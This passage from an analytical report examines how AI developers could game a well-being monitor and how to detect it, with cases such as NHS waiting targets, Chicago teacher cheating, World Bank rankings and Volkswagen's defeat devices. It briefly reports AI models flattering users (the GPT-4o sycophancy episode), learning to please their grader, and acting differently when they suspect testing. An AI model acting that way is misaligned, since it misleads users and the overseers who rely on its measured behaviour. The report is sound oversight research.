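The site's operators are probably right that luck alone adds little to a score when each model gets thousands of votes. Luck matters more in an annual survey. If the survey's typical error on the index is 0.01, a company that tests ten equally good versions and publishes the best result gains about 0.015 on average, which is five times the hypothetical assistant's true effect on adult users.

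The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also argues that choosing a version that is actually better isn't a bias, because benchmarks are partly meant to help companies do that. This argument holds only to the extent that the votes measure what matters. A company that tests ten versions and releases the one whose users sound happiest may have chosen the version that flatters users most, and collecting more votes won't correct that.

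### Improving only when the survey is due

English emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, which may have delayed help for other emergencies.

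Officially, 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Gaming, old record systems and patients' memories may each explain part of the gap. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waiting times probably improved, though by less than the official figures suggested.

Other results also point to some real progress. In March 2003, official figures showed almost nobody in England waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings, the share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. But Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because there was no systematic audit.

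An AI company could time its improvements to a survey far more easily than a hospital could, since it can change a model's instructions overnight and change them back two weeks later. In the invented case, the survey asks teenagers how often they saw friends or family in the past week. Suppose that for the two weeks around the survey, the company has the assistant end conversations early and suggest going out. The share of teenagers who see people often rises from 74% to 80%, then drops back. The monitor publishes 80%, but the average over the year is 74.2%.

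Developers may also hold improvements back. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so managers learned to beat the plan by only a little. If the monitor judges an assistant by its change since last year, a developer with two improvements ready has a reason to release one now and save the other for the next year.

Between 7% and 33% of the health organisations in the studies that Bevan and Hood cite had gamed their figures, so most may have reported honestly. Bevan and Hood warn that this can change as honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. AI developers compete directly for customers, so a careful company could lose sales to a rival that had only timed its updates to raise its score.

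### Training for the test

A company that knows the questions in advance can prepare for those specific questions. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, and on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Wins against a standard model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
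|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from Chatbot Arena because its prompts never change and an AI model judges the answers instead of people. That is a fair objection to claims about the leaderboard itself, but ArenaHard is the closer comparison for a well-being monitor, since behaviour tests such as ImpactBench also use set criteria and an AI judge.

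Changing the questions does less to prevent gaming if the new ones resemble the old. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Chatbot Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company that had the December prompts could prepare for some of the January ones in advance.

The AI system itself may learn to aim for high test scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to do what their grader rewards even when users or developers want something else.

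Developers can prepare people for a test as well as models. If the monitor reused the same reading and reasoning tasks every year, the invented assistant could offer teenagers short quizzes in that format. Their average score might return from 44 to 50 even if they were no better at reading a book or building an argument. The company could advertise the quizzes as a learning feature, and some teenagers would probably learn something from them.

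### Pleasing the people who answer

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

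Most of the usual checks missed the problem. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. The company's own measure of satisfaction was misleading even without any deliberate attempt to game it.

User ratings also miss harm that people don't connect with the product, such as the lower satisfaction with real-world interactions in the flattery trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. A monitor that asks about people's lives is safer, but it still depends on what they say. Suppose the invented assistant sends every user a cheerful weekly message about how many hours it has saved them, and this leads users to report 12 more minutes of free time a day than they otherwise would. The index pooled by size rises by 0.021,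 although users have no more free time than before.

It would be hard to prove that a company sent such a message to game the scores. People may like to know how they spend their time, and the estimate in the message might be correct. The company could also have sent it as ordinary marketing, without thinking about the monitor.

### Lobbying over indicators and weights

A company can try to change the dashboard's rules without changing its product or its users. In the third year of the invented case, keeping emotional dependence off the list of indicators would leave the teenagers' index 0.07 higher, which is more than the 0.063 gained from the company's improvements to homework help and everything else since the first year. Paying a few experts to question the new indicator would probably cost much less than redesigning the assistant.

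Some of those experts' objections might be right, because companies know their products well and will notice real mistakes in an indicator. But companies have little reason to point out mistakes that benefit them, so even honest criticism will push the list of indicators in their favour. They could also campaign to change the weights by urging users to submit exaggerated ratings.

Pressure over a ranking can lead to improper changes in the data behind it, as the World Bank's Doing Business report shows. The report ranked 190 countries on how easy it was to do business there, using 41 indicators (World Bank, *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*), and governments cared a great deal about their place. In 2021, the Bank hired a law firm to find out how some figures had changed. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing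 Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

China was due to fall to 85th place in the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business rankings. According to a press account quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, in the days before publication staff first tried adding data for Hong Kong to China's scores. When that failed, they changed China's indicators for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. Tech Observer reports that China stayed at 78th. The investigators alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had become directly involved. Georgieva said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

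The *Doing Business* ranking relied on lawyers, accountants and other professionals to describe their country's rules. According to NDTV, an external panel that reviewed the ranking's methods also heard of multiple cases in which governments had pressed these professionals to change their answers (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Business*). Employers could put similar pressure on customer-service workers if the monitor recruited them through their managers.

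The Bank had its own conflict of interest. According to Bloomberg's *World Bank Was Advised to Overhaul Report Ranking Nations* (2021), the panel urged it to stop its staff from selling advice to the countries it assessed. An AI monitor would have the same conflict if it earned money by advising developers on how to improve their scores.

A ranking can remain influential even when experts doubt it. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* found that the indicators had informed about 64% of the World Bank Group's country strategies in the financial years 2010 to 2020. Yet only 26% of the views that the Bank Group's experts expressed in interviews supported using the indicators to monitor or evaluate reforms.

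AI leaderboards may be similar. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer-science researchers and found deep distrust of leaderboards but continued use of them as rough guides. The sample is tiny, and five of the eight knew little about leaderboards beforehand. Still, if people use a score they don't fully trust, companies have a reason to raise it.

### Whether more indicators make gaming harder

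A monitor's designers might hope that nobody can game twenty indicators at once. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives some support for this. Improving different indicators usually requires different actions, and those actions often conflict. Adding an indicator also protects something that would otherwise have zero weight, as art and science do when a school judges teachers only on reading and arithmetic.

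The invented case of the teenagers shows how using more than one indicator can help. If free time were the only indicator, an assistant that did their homework would look like a pure success. When skills are also included, the six-point drop in their test score cancels three-quarters of the gain from free time, based on the teenagers' own weights.

Adding indicators also reduces how much a developer can raise the index by gaming just one of them. If a trick raises one indicator by 0.10, the index rises by 0.025 when there are four equally weighted indicators, but by only 0.005 when there are twenty.

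This protection disappears when one trick works on many indicators at once. Manheim's example is a school that adds tests in more subjects to prevent gaming, which does nothing if pupils cheat on every test. In the invented monitor, three of the four indicators depend on what people say about themselves. These carry 0.75 of the adult users' weight and 0.70 of the teenagers'. If flattered users answer just 0.05 more favourably on each, the index pooled by size rises by

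0.80 × 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035.

That is almost all of the published rise of 0.038, even though the workers, who have no reason to feel flattered, contribute nothing to it. Sixteen more survey questions would barely change the result if people answered them in the same mood.

Doing Business had 41 indicators, and changes to three of them were enough to keep China seven places higher. Many of the indicators measured legal rules rather than what happened in practice, so a government could improve several of them by rewriting rules that officials didn't follow. The panel advised also measuring what happens on the ground.

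The English star ratings had even more targets, but a small set of "key targets" mattered most, so managers knew which ones to concentrate on. A separate study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its treatment.

A long list of indicators also gives companies more results to choose from in their advertising. As with false alarms, adding indicators raises the chance that at least one improves by luck, and the company can put that one on its website.

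Little theory exists on how many indicators are enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures might weaken Goodhart's law, but leave the question to future work. The cases here suggest that the variety of data sources matters more than the number of indicators. A company would need four different tricks to game a skills test, a time diary, employers' staff records and a survey of non-users, whereas one cheerful message might raise its scores on all twenty questions in a survey of its users.

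## Detecting gaming and limiting it

Most gaming leaves a pattern in the data, but legitimate changes can leave nearly the same one, so a monitor needs a second check for every warning sign.

| What a company might do | Sign in the data | Innocent explanation | Check that separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at the published indicator instead of the whole dimension | Published and held-back indicators move apart | The two measure different parts of the dimension | Look for the same gap among similar people without the assistant, then examine what changed in the product |
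| Do just enough to clear a floor, or adjust records near it | Results bunch just above the floor | Employers made real improvements where they were closest to failing | Interview staff again at the workplaces that barely passed |
| Influence who answers | The surveyed population shifts, for instance towards light users | The product now attracts different people | Compare the respondents with a sample that the company had no part in drawing |
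| Improve the product only when a survey is due | Scores jump near measurement dates and then fall back | School holidays, or a release that happened to come out that week | Look for the jump in the comparison group, and survey again on random dates |
| Please the people who answer | Satisfaction rises while complaints or signs of dependence rise too | The product has more users, or complaining has become easier | Count complaints per user, and ask the same people about satisfaction and dependence |
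| Test many versions and publish the best result | The score drops in the next survey | Bad luck in one survey | Compare the results of every version the company tested |

Rising satisfaction alongside rising dependence is probably the hardest of these to interpret, because models can encourage both even when no one is trying to raise survey scores. In the ImpactBench tests by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, models dealt constructively with the grievance behind a user's complaint 98.3% of the time, but they avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of the conversations that tested for it.

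Lobbying over the list of indicators doesn't show up in the readings, so the monitor can respond only by keeping a public record of who asked for each change to the list.

### Testing whether two measures have moved apart

In another variant of the invented case, the published indicator is the share of teenage users who saw friends or family on at least three days in the past week. It rises from 74% to 77.3%, a gain of 0.06 on the monitor's scale. The held-back indicator is the number of hours teenagers spent with friends or family in person, which a separate sample records in a one-day diary. Its score falls by 0.01. Each change in score has a standard error of 0.015, and the samples are independent.

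1. The gap between the two changes is 0.06 − (−0.01) = 0.07.
2. The standard error of the gap is √(0.015² + 0.015²) = 0.021.
3. The gap is therefore about 3.3 standard errors. If both scores had really changed by the same amount, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 1,000 surveys.

The monitor makes this comparison for four dimensions in each of three groups, which makes 12 tests, so it should use a stricter threshold of about 2.9 standard errors. The gap still exceeds that threshold.

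This is good evidence that the two measures differ for some reason other than sampling luck. It doesn't show that the company did anything wrong, or even that either measure is mistaken. Teenagers may be meeting friends on more days but for less time. The company may have added a reminder to make plans because it honestly believed that would help. The gap of 0.07 also doesn't show how much of the published gain is false.

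The comparison group can rule out one innocent explanation, that the two measures drifted apart for all teenagers that year. Suppose there is no gap among teenagers without the assistant. The difference between the two groups' gaps is still 0.07, but it depends on four estimates instead of two, so its standard error is 0.03. The difference is then only 2.3 standard errors, which is below the stricter threshold, and the monitor would need about one and a half times as many respondents just to reach it.

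A standard error of 0.015 on the published indicator requires about 5,400 teenagers in each round, and the diary needs its own sample. Even with samples this large, the simple test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 0.06 or more, so it would miss a lot of modest gaming.

A company can also pass the test while gaming both measures. If the assistant flatters teenagers into describing their social lives more favourably, the survey answers and the diaries may both improve. A held-back measure from another source, such as parents' reports, would be harder to influence this way.

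### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Low scores on a yearly test could put a Chicago school on probation and make pupils repeat a grade, which gave teachers a reason to alter answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

They had every answer pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave from 1993 to 2000, and searched for two signs of cheating. One was a large jump in a class's scores that mostly vanished the following year. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as identical blocks on many pupils' sheets, or pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

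Either sign can arise by chance. Jacob and Levitt therefore counted the classrooms that had both, and subtracted the number that would have both by coincidence. In its simplest form, the calculation is

excess = *B* − *N* × *S* × *A*,

where *N* is the number of classrooms and *B* is the number with both signs. *S* is the share with odd scores among classrooms with normal answers, and *A* is the share with odd answers among classrooms with normal scores. In an invented district with 1,000 classrooms, *S* = 0.05 and *A* = 0.04, coincidence accounts for two classrooms. If 42 have both signs, about 40 need another explanation.

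This version assumes that the two signs are unrelated in honest classrooms. For the real estimate, Jacob and Levitt measured the relationship between the signs among classrooms with fairly ordinary answers, where few teachers were likely to have cheated. They found almost none there, but odd scores were far more common among the classrooms with the strangest answers. The excess came to about 200 classrooms a year.

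The true number was probably higher, because the method missed many moderate cases when Jacob and Levitt tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves. It found little cheating when they randomly assigned pupils to imaginary classrooms, which suggests that it produces few false alarms.

The school system then let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions directly. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how 117 classrooms took a different version of the test in spring 2002, three to four weeks after the first. Specially trained staff gave the retest and guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a school year.

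| Classrooms | Change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and odd answers | −16.2 |
| Odd answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip about cheating | −6.8 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | −2.3 |
| Large gains with normal answers | Slight rise |

The last two groups were needed to test whether low effort explained the drop in the most suspicious classes, since staff had told pupils that the retest wouldn't count. Lower effort should have reduced scores in the other classes too, but they hardly fell. The contrast was weaker in maths, where scores fell by more than 10 points in both groups with odd answers and by 3.3 points in classes with large gains and normal answers.

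The retest also cleared teachers whose pupils really had learned a lot. An AI monitor needs a similar way to clear honest developers, because one that greatly improves its product will look suspicious at first.

None of the four classrooms reported in anonymous tips would have qualified for a retest on the statistics alone, but their scores dropped on the retest. Four classrooms are too few to prove much, but the drop is a reason to take complaints seriously even when the data look normal.

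### Growth figures and night-time lights

Governments can also exaggerate statistics about themselves. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official economic growth with the growth in night-time light that satellites recorded. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and the light would be very hard for a government to fake.

Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that he first used democracies with reliable figures to establish how growth in light normally relates to reported GDP growth. He then looked for departures from that relationship in autocracies. According to a summary of the study by the Becker Friedman Institute, the data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported higher GDP growth than democracies, overstating their yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose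 economy grew by 2% would typically report 2.7%.

Martinez checked many economic differences, including structure and level of development, that could lead autocracies to produce less light for the same output. They didn't account for the gap. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), he also found that the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate.

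That timing makes deliberate exaggeration the most likely explanation, but the estimate is an average across autocracies, so it can't establish that a particular government falsified a particular figure. An AI monitor could face the same limit. It might find that published scores exceed held-back ones mainly for products whose sales depend on the scores, but not have enough data to accuse any one company.

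### Volkswagen cars on the road

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five city, highway and hill routes in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

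On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

Cold engines pollute more, and the laboratory test included a cold start, while the road tests began with warm engines. Temperature should therefore have made the laboratory results worse, so it couldn't explain the difference. Thompson and colleagues still warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

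The usual checks had found nothing. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that manufacturers ran their own follow-up tests, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem that a recall would fix. A BMW had met the emissions targets in the same road tests, so clean diesel cars were technically possible.

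The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes software in Volkswagen cars that turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an official test. In normal driving, the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the permitted level. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. In September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had this software.

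The road tests were cheap for what they uncovered. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's award at about 69,000 dollars, or roughly 14 cents for each of those cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) commissioned the project to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, not to search for fraud, according to a timeline by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019).

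Suspicion turned into proof slowly. The road tests took place from March to May 2013, more than two years before the admission. Investigators could still test the same cars after that delay, but a developer that replaced its model every seven weeks would go through about 17 versions in that time, so a monitor needs access to stored copies of old ones.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, a problem that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge in their own benchmark. This weakens behaviour tests more than surveys of people, because people's lives reflect how the assistant behaves outside tests.

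The ICCT drew up two emission thresholds for European diesel cars, based on expected engine behaviour and data from other vehicles. A banned device was likely in cars above the lower threshold and almost certain in cars above the higher one. A monitor could similarly set a low threshold for asking a developer questions and a much higher one for accusing it of gaming the scores.

### Held-back and rotating indicators

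Chicago's retest is probably the best model for a held-back indicator, because the second test measured the same skills with different questions. The main expense is the extra sample. The designers also have to check that the indicator works before using it, without inviting public comment on it.

A held-back indicator won't stay secret for long. Every respondent sees the questions, and some teenagers will probably ask the assistant to help answer them, which puts the questions in the developer's logs. Staff should assume that the indicator is public after one round.

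Rotating the questions is a milder form of secrecy. The monitor could publish ten possible questions for each dimension and draw two at random each year. If a company has prepared for three of the ten, the chance that it has prepared for both drawn questions is 3/10 × 2/9, or 1 in 15. Preparing for all ten would take more work and, if the questions are varied enough, might force the company to improve the product.

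But if all ten indicators are survey questions, flattery could raise the scores on all of them. Rotating indicators also breaks the time series, so the monitor should keep at least one indicator in each dimension from year to year.

### Secrecy and the right to know

Keeping indicators secret conflicts with the reason for asking people for weights. A teenager who puts 0.40 of her weight on social connections is entitled to know which indicator the monitor multiplies by 0.40. If the indicator is secret, she can't object that it ignores online friends or counts a family argument as time well spent.

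Outsiders also cannot usefully criticize secret indicators. ImpactBench publishes its metrics and conversations, and its outside experts reviewed a small part of them. In 33 assessments, they judged the example conversations adequate 20 times and inadequate three times, and were unsure ten times. Similar faults in a secret indicator could go unnoticed for years. Monitor staff could also choose a convenient indicator after seeing the results, and nobody outside would know.

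The best compromise is to keep held-back indicators out of the index and use them to check the public ones. The elicited weights then apply only to the public indicators. If the held-back and public results disagree, the monitor publishes the usual reading with a warning beside it. However, a company can still raise the headline number by gaming the public indicators, at least until readers take the warning seriously.

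A few further steps would make the remaining secrecy easier to accept:

- **A sealed list.** Before the survey, staff publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the list of held-back indicators. It is practically impossible to write a different list with the same code. When staff release the list afterwards, anyone can confirm that they didn't change it.
- **A small panel from the affected groups.** Teenagers, workers and other users review the indicators in confidence and can reject any that misrepresent a dimension. Each extra member increases the risk of a leak.
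- **Delayed publication.** The questions, the results and the anonymised data come out with the yearly report. People then wait months to see the evidence, but they do see it.

Warnings about serious harm shouldn't wait for the yearly report. If answers to a held-back question show that many teenagers feel desperate without the assistant, telling people is much more important than keeping the question secret.

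### Timing and sampling

To guard against improvements that last only two weeks, the monitor can interview different people throughout the year, so that the survey has no start date. An unannounced survey might not be enough, because the assistant's developer could learn that it had started as soon as users mentioned it in their conversations.

In the earlier example of a two-week change to the assistant, spreading the interviews evenly over the year would lower the measured share of teenagers who often saw friends or family from 80% to 74.2%.

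A continuous survey needs interviewers all year and is less precise about any given week. With 5,400 interviews a year, about 208 fall within any two weeks, and the standard error for those weeks is about 3 points. A short burst of good behaviour is therefore nearly worthless to the developer, but the survey can't reliably detect it. To detect it, staff would need the developer's record of when it changed the model or its instructions.

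Independent sampling is harder because only the company has a full list of users. Suppose 5% of the country's 13- to 17-year-olds use the invented assistant. To find 5,400 of them through schools, the monitor would have to contact about 108,000 pupils, even if everyone replied.

A cheaper option is to draw the main sample from the company's list and check it against a small school survey. A survey of about 6,000 pupils would include 300 users. If a third of those 300 are heavy users but only a tenth of the people on the company's list are, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The difference could have an innocent cause, such as teenagers who use a parent's account, but the monitor would know that its main sample was wrong. Schools and parents would have to agree to the survey, and those who refuse may differ from those who take part.

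The monitor also has to control which versions of a product enter the comparison. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every result permanently, including results for private versions, and suggest limiting each company to testing three versions at once. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. If every poor result became public, companies might test fewer risky ideas, or test them where the monitor couldn't see.

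### Floors and audits of raw data

Floors prevent some gaming, but each one also gives companies a score to aim for. Suppose ten employers in the invented case have average job-quality scores within two points of the floor of 50, and nine of them are above it. If each were equally likely to be above or below the floor, nine or more would be above it only about 1% of the time.

That justifies a closer look but not an accusation, because employers who know about the floor may have worked hard to reach it. Independent interviewers can ask a new sample of workers at those nine firms the same questions. If the new scores are similar, the floor has worked as intended.

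The monitor should also publish the share of workers who score below 50, so that helping only the better-off staff doesn't look like success. Employers may then concentrate on workers at 48 or 49 and neglect those at 20, so the monitor needs to publish the lowest scores too.

Audits of raw data can reveal tampering that averages would not show. Jacob and Levitt could search for odd patterns only because they had each pupil's answer to each question. A monitor should therefore keep individual answers and the time of each interview, and call some respondents back to confirm what they said. The monitor also needs the developer's original logs, because the developer's summary could leave out evidence of tampering.

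Loss of privacy is the greatest drawback of auditing, since a teenager's conversations with an assistant can be more revealing than a diary. Auditors can do much of their work with usage times, account counts and records of model changes. They should read conversations only with the user's consent, even though this means they will miss some gaming.

Audits also take time and money, so auditors have to choose their targets. If they pick 10% of employers at random each year, an employer that falsifies its records every year has a 41% chance of being audited within five years. Auditing the employers that look most suspicious finds more cases for the same money, but auditors still need some random audits to learn how often honest employers' figures fail to match.

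Even a successful audit programme may be limited by money and resistance. In 2002 Chicago had money to retest at most 120 classrooms, fewer than the roughly 200 where Jacob and Levitt thought cheating took place each year. A few principals and parents refused to allow the retest. Officials also limited how many classrooms they retested in any one school because retesting caused bad feeling. This limit made it harder to find schools where administrators had organised the cheating.

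## Deciding who runs the monitor and what a bad reading leads to

Jacob and Levitt could retest Chicago's classrooms because the school system agreed to it. A monitor of AI systems can't count on similar cooperation from developers, or even from the government that sets it up. Governments have passed laws requiring them to use well-being dashboards, then paid little attention to the results.

### What happened in France, Italy and New Zealand

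France's 2015 law requires the government to report to Parliament on the first Tuesday of October, in time for the budget debate. The report must show how a set of well-being indicators has changed and assess the government's main reforms against them. Parliament may debate the report but is not required to.

The government's 2017 report was due on 3 October but came out on 21 February 2018, months after the budget debate had ended, according to Brimont and Pagnon (2018) in *Tools to rejuvenate the budget debate are available. So let's use them!*. They conclude that the report had no effect on how the government managed public policy. When Peyrol (2018), a member of the governing party, asked where the report was in *Absence de remise du rapport sur les nouveaux indicateurs de richesse*, the finance ministry promised to start assessing reforms against the indicators in 2019.

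In 2021 another member, Raphan, in *Indicateurs extra-financiers de l'action publique*, asked for the 2019 and 2020 reports. The ministry replied that the pandemic had delayed the 2020 edition, and described the report as a complement to existing sources of information. The National Assembly later rejected a request for a new report, made by Sas, Arrighi and colleagues (2023) in *Amendement No 15*. The politician behind the law then accused the government of refusing to publish the report since 2019 (Sas, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement No 24*).

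Sas sits in opposition and has an interest in the law's success, but the ministry's replies fit her account. The statistical office, INSEE, kept publishing the ten indicators, which showed that healthy life expectancy had fallen for two years in a row and that the share of people in material hardship had risen from 11% in 2015 to 12.3% in 2023. So France still has the measurements but has lost the part of the law that made the government respond to them.

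Italy has been far more reliable. Since 2017, its finance ministry has reported to Parliament on well-being indicators such as absolute poverty, obesity and the length of civil court cases. *Bes in the economic and financial documents*, by the national statistical office, Istat, shows that the ministry forecast four indicators in 2017 and eight of the current 12 in 2025, taking budget measures into account. The ministry has also simulated how policies such as universal child benefits affect poverty. The Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze's *Relazione Sugli Indicatori di Benessere Equo e Sostenibile* (2026) continues the series.

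Opinions differ on whether anyone uses these reports. OECD's *Italy's Equitable and Sustainable Well-being (Bes) Indicators* calls the indicators a point of reference for budget debates, but doesn't name a budget measure that changed because of them. Two constitutional lawyers, Bertoldi and Malvicini (2025), report in *Costituzionalismo numerico o costituzionalismo simbolico* that Parliament doesn't discuss the indicators when debating the budget, and that the indicators have very little influence on how the state evaluates its laws. They blame a weak link between making policy and evaluating it, and an institutional culture that still treats GDP as the main measure of a policy's benefits. Five years after the reports began, the OECD working paper *The Equitable and Sustainable Well-being Framework in Italy* was still proposing ways to bring the indicators into budget decisions.

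New Zealand offers the best evidence that a dashboard influenced a decision. OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora Framework* describes how the Treasury used its dashboard to draw up 12 possible priorities for the 2019 budget, which officials and experts then narrowed to five. Ministries also had to refer to the framework's dimensions when arguing that spending was good value. An article on The Conversation says that most of the government's choices were still about changes at the margin, but that it now made them differently.

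In 2020 Parliament turned part of this into law. The finance minister had to state well-being objectives each year and explain how they had guided the budget, and the Treasury had to report on well-being every four years. In 2024 the next government met the first duty simply by declaring that its general policy goals were also its well-being objectives.

The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) recommended repealing these duties. It cited an assessment by Derek Gill, who found that they had made no appreciable practical difference to major budget decisions, with exceptions among some small programmes. The Treasury also considered a stricter law that would hold governments accountable for outcomes, but thought later governments would be more likely to amend or repeal it. The Treasury's own review panel criticised the lack of public consultation. DPA (2025), a disabled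 people's organisation, warned that repeal would reduce accountability and deprive disabled people of important data.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2026) became law on 1 April 2026, and the changes took effect by July. In the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), Finance Minister Nicola Willis said the Treasury should focus on economic and fiscal advice instead of "hazy feel-good ideas". Future governments may still set well-being objectives. A month later, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP still listed New Zealand's well-being budgets among its examples of lasting success.

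A law can fail because it requires too little, as in France and Italy, or because a new government removes it. New Zealand's Treasury considered another of its jobs more important, so the well-being report was an obvious thing to cut. That is a reason to give an AI monitor to a body whose main work is measurement, and to make another body responsible for responding to its readings.

### Who should run it

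Four kinds of organisation could run the monitor, and none of them is good at everything.

| Operator | Independence | Access to data | Money | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical office | Usually high, though government sets its budget | Good for households, poor for developers' records | Stable but tight | Usually high |
| AI regulator | Lower, since results also reflect on its own decisions | Good for developers' records, if the law allows | Taxes or fees | Depends on its record |
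| Independent institute | High if no single funder dominates | Depends on consent | Often short grants | Has to be earned |
| Developers | Low | Excellent for users, poor for everyone else | Ample | Low when they assess their own products |

A statistical office is the best choice for the main surveys. It already knows how to sample households and keep answers confidential, and it can reach people who have never heard of the product. The UN group wants national statistical offices to coordinate its dashboard. Ireland's statistical office hosts the country's well-being dashboard, and the Government of Ireland's *Initial Well-being Dashboard of Indicators* states that the results had no influence on the choice of indicators. Whoever runs an AI monitor also needs to choose its indicators without regard to the results.

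Statistical offices are often slow, and few have run experiments on commercial products, so an independent institute could run the trials and look after the held-back indicators. The regulator would demand records from developers and order remedies, but it shouldn't control the surveys, because it might be reluctant to publish evidence that a product it had approved was harmful. Developers should supply data and comment on the results before publication, but they should have no power to delay publication.

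When the work is split between bodies, each can wait for another to act. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari found that getting governments to use alternatives to GDP is harder than collecting the data, and they recommend involving finance and planning ministries as well as statisticians. For an AI monitor, that means the regulator should decide before the first survey what it will do about a bad result.

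A levy on developers could fund the monitor, with the amount fixed in advance by law so that no company can threaten to withdraw its share. In the invented case, the monitor surveys three groups and three comparison groups. At 5,400 interviews per group and an invented price of 50 dollars per interview, the surveys cost 1.62 million dollars a year, or about 1.70 dollars for each of the assistant's 950,000 users. The same surveys would cost 17 dollars per user for a product with 95,000 users, so a monitor would have to limit itself to widely used products or survey people about several small ones together.

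### What current law could do

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires this kind of monitor, but several could supply part of the data or force part of a response.

| Law | What it requires | Does it reach well-being? | Does it reach non-users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers track performance after release and report serious incidents | Only serious harm, such as damage to health | Yes, if an incident harms them |
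| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers assess and reduce large-scale risks | Partly, through public health and fundamental rights | Yes, in principle |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines assess risks every year and open data to approved researchers | Yes, it names physical and mental well-being | Partly, through risks to society |
| US bills for a frontier AI regulator | Nothing yet, because none is law | Only if Congress adds it | Only if Congress adds it |

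**The AI Act.** Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must check after release that the systems still meet its requirements. This is called post-market monitoring, and its purpose differs from that of this monitor, which tracks well-being. An assistant that answers customers' questions probably isn't high-risk, although it might be if it also assigned calls to staff based on their individual behaviour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, so whoever runs the monitor shouldn't count on having post-market data before then.

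The rules for the most capable general-purpose models give the Commission stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the developer. The Commission could use these powers to obtain the history of model changes, which the monitor needs to detect gaming. But it would be much harder to argue that worse jobs at several firms are a risk on the scale these rules are meant for.

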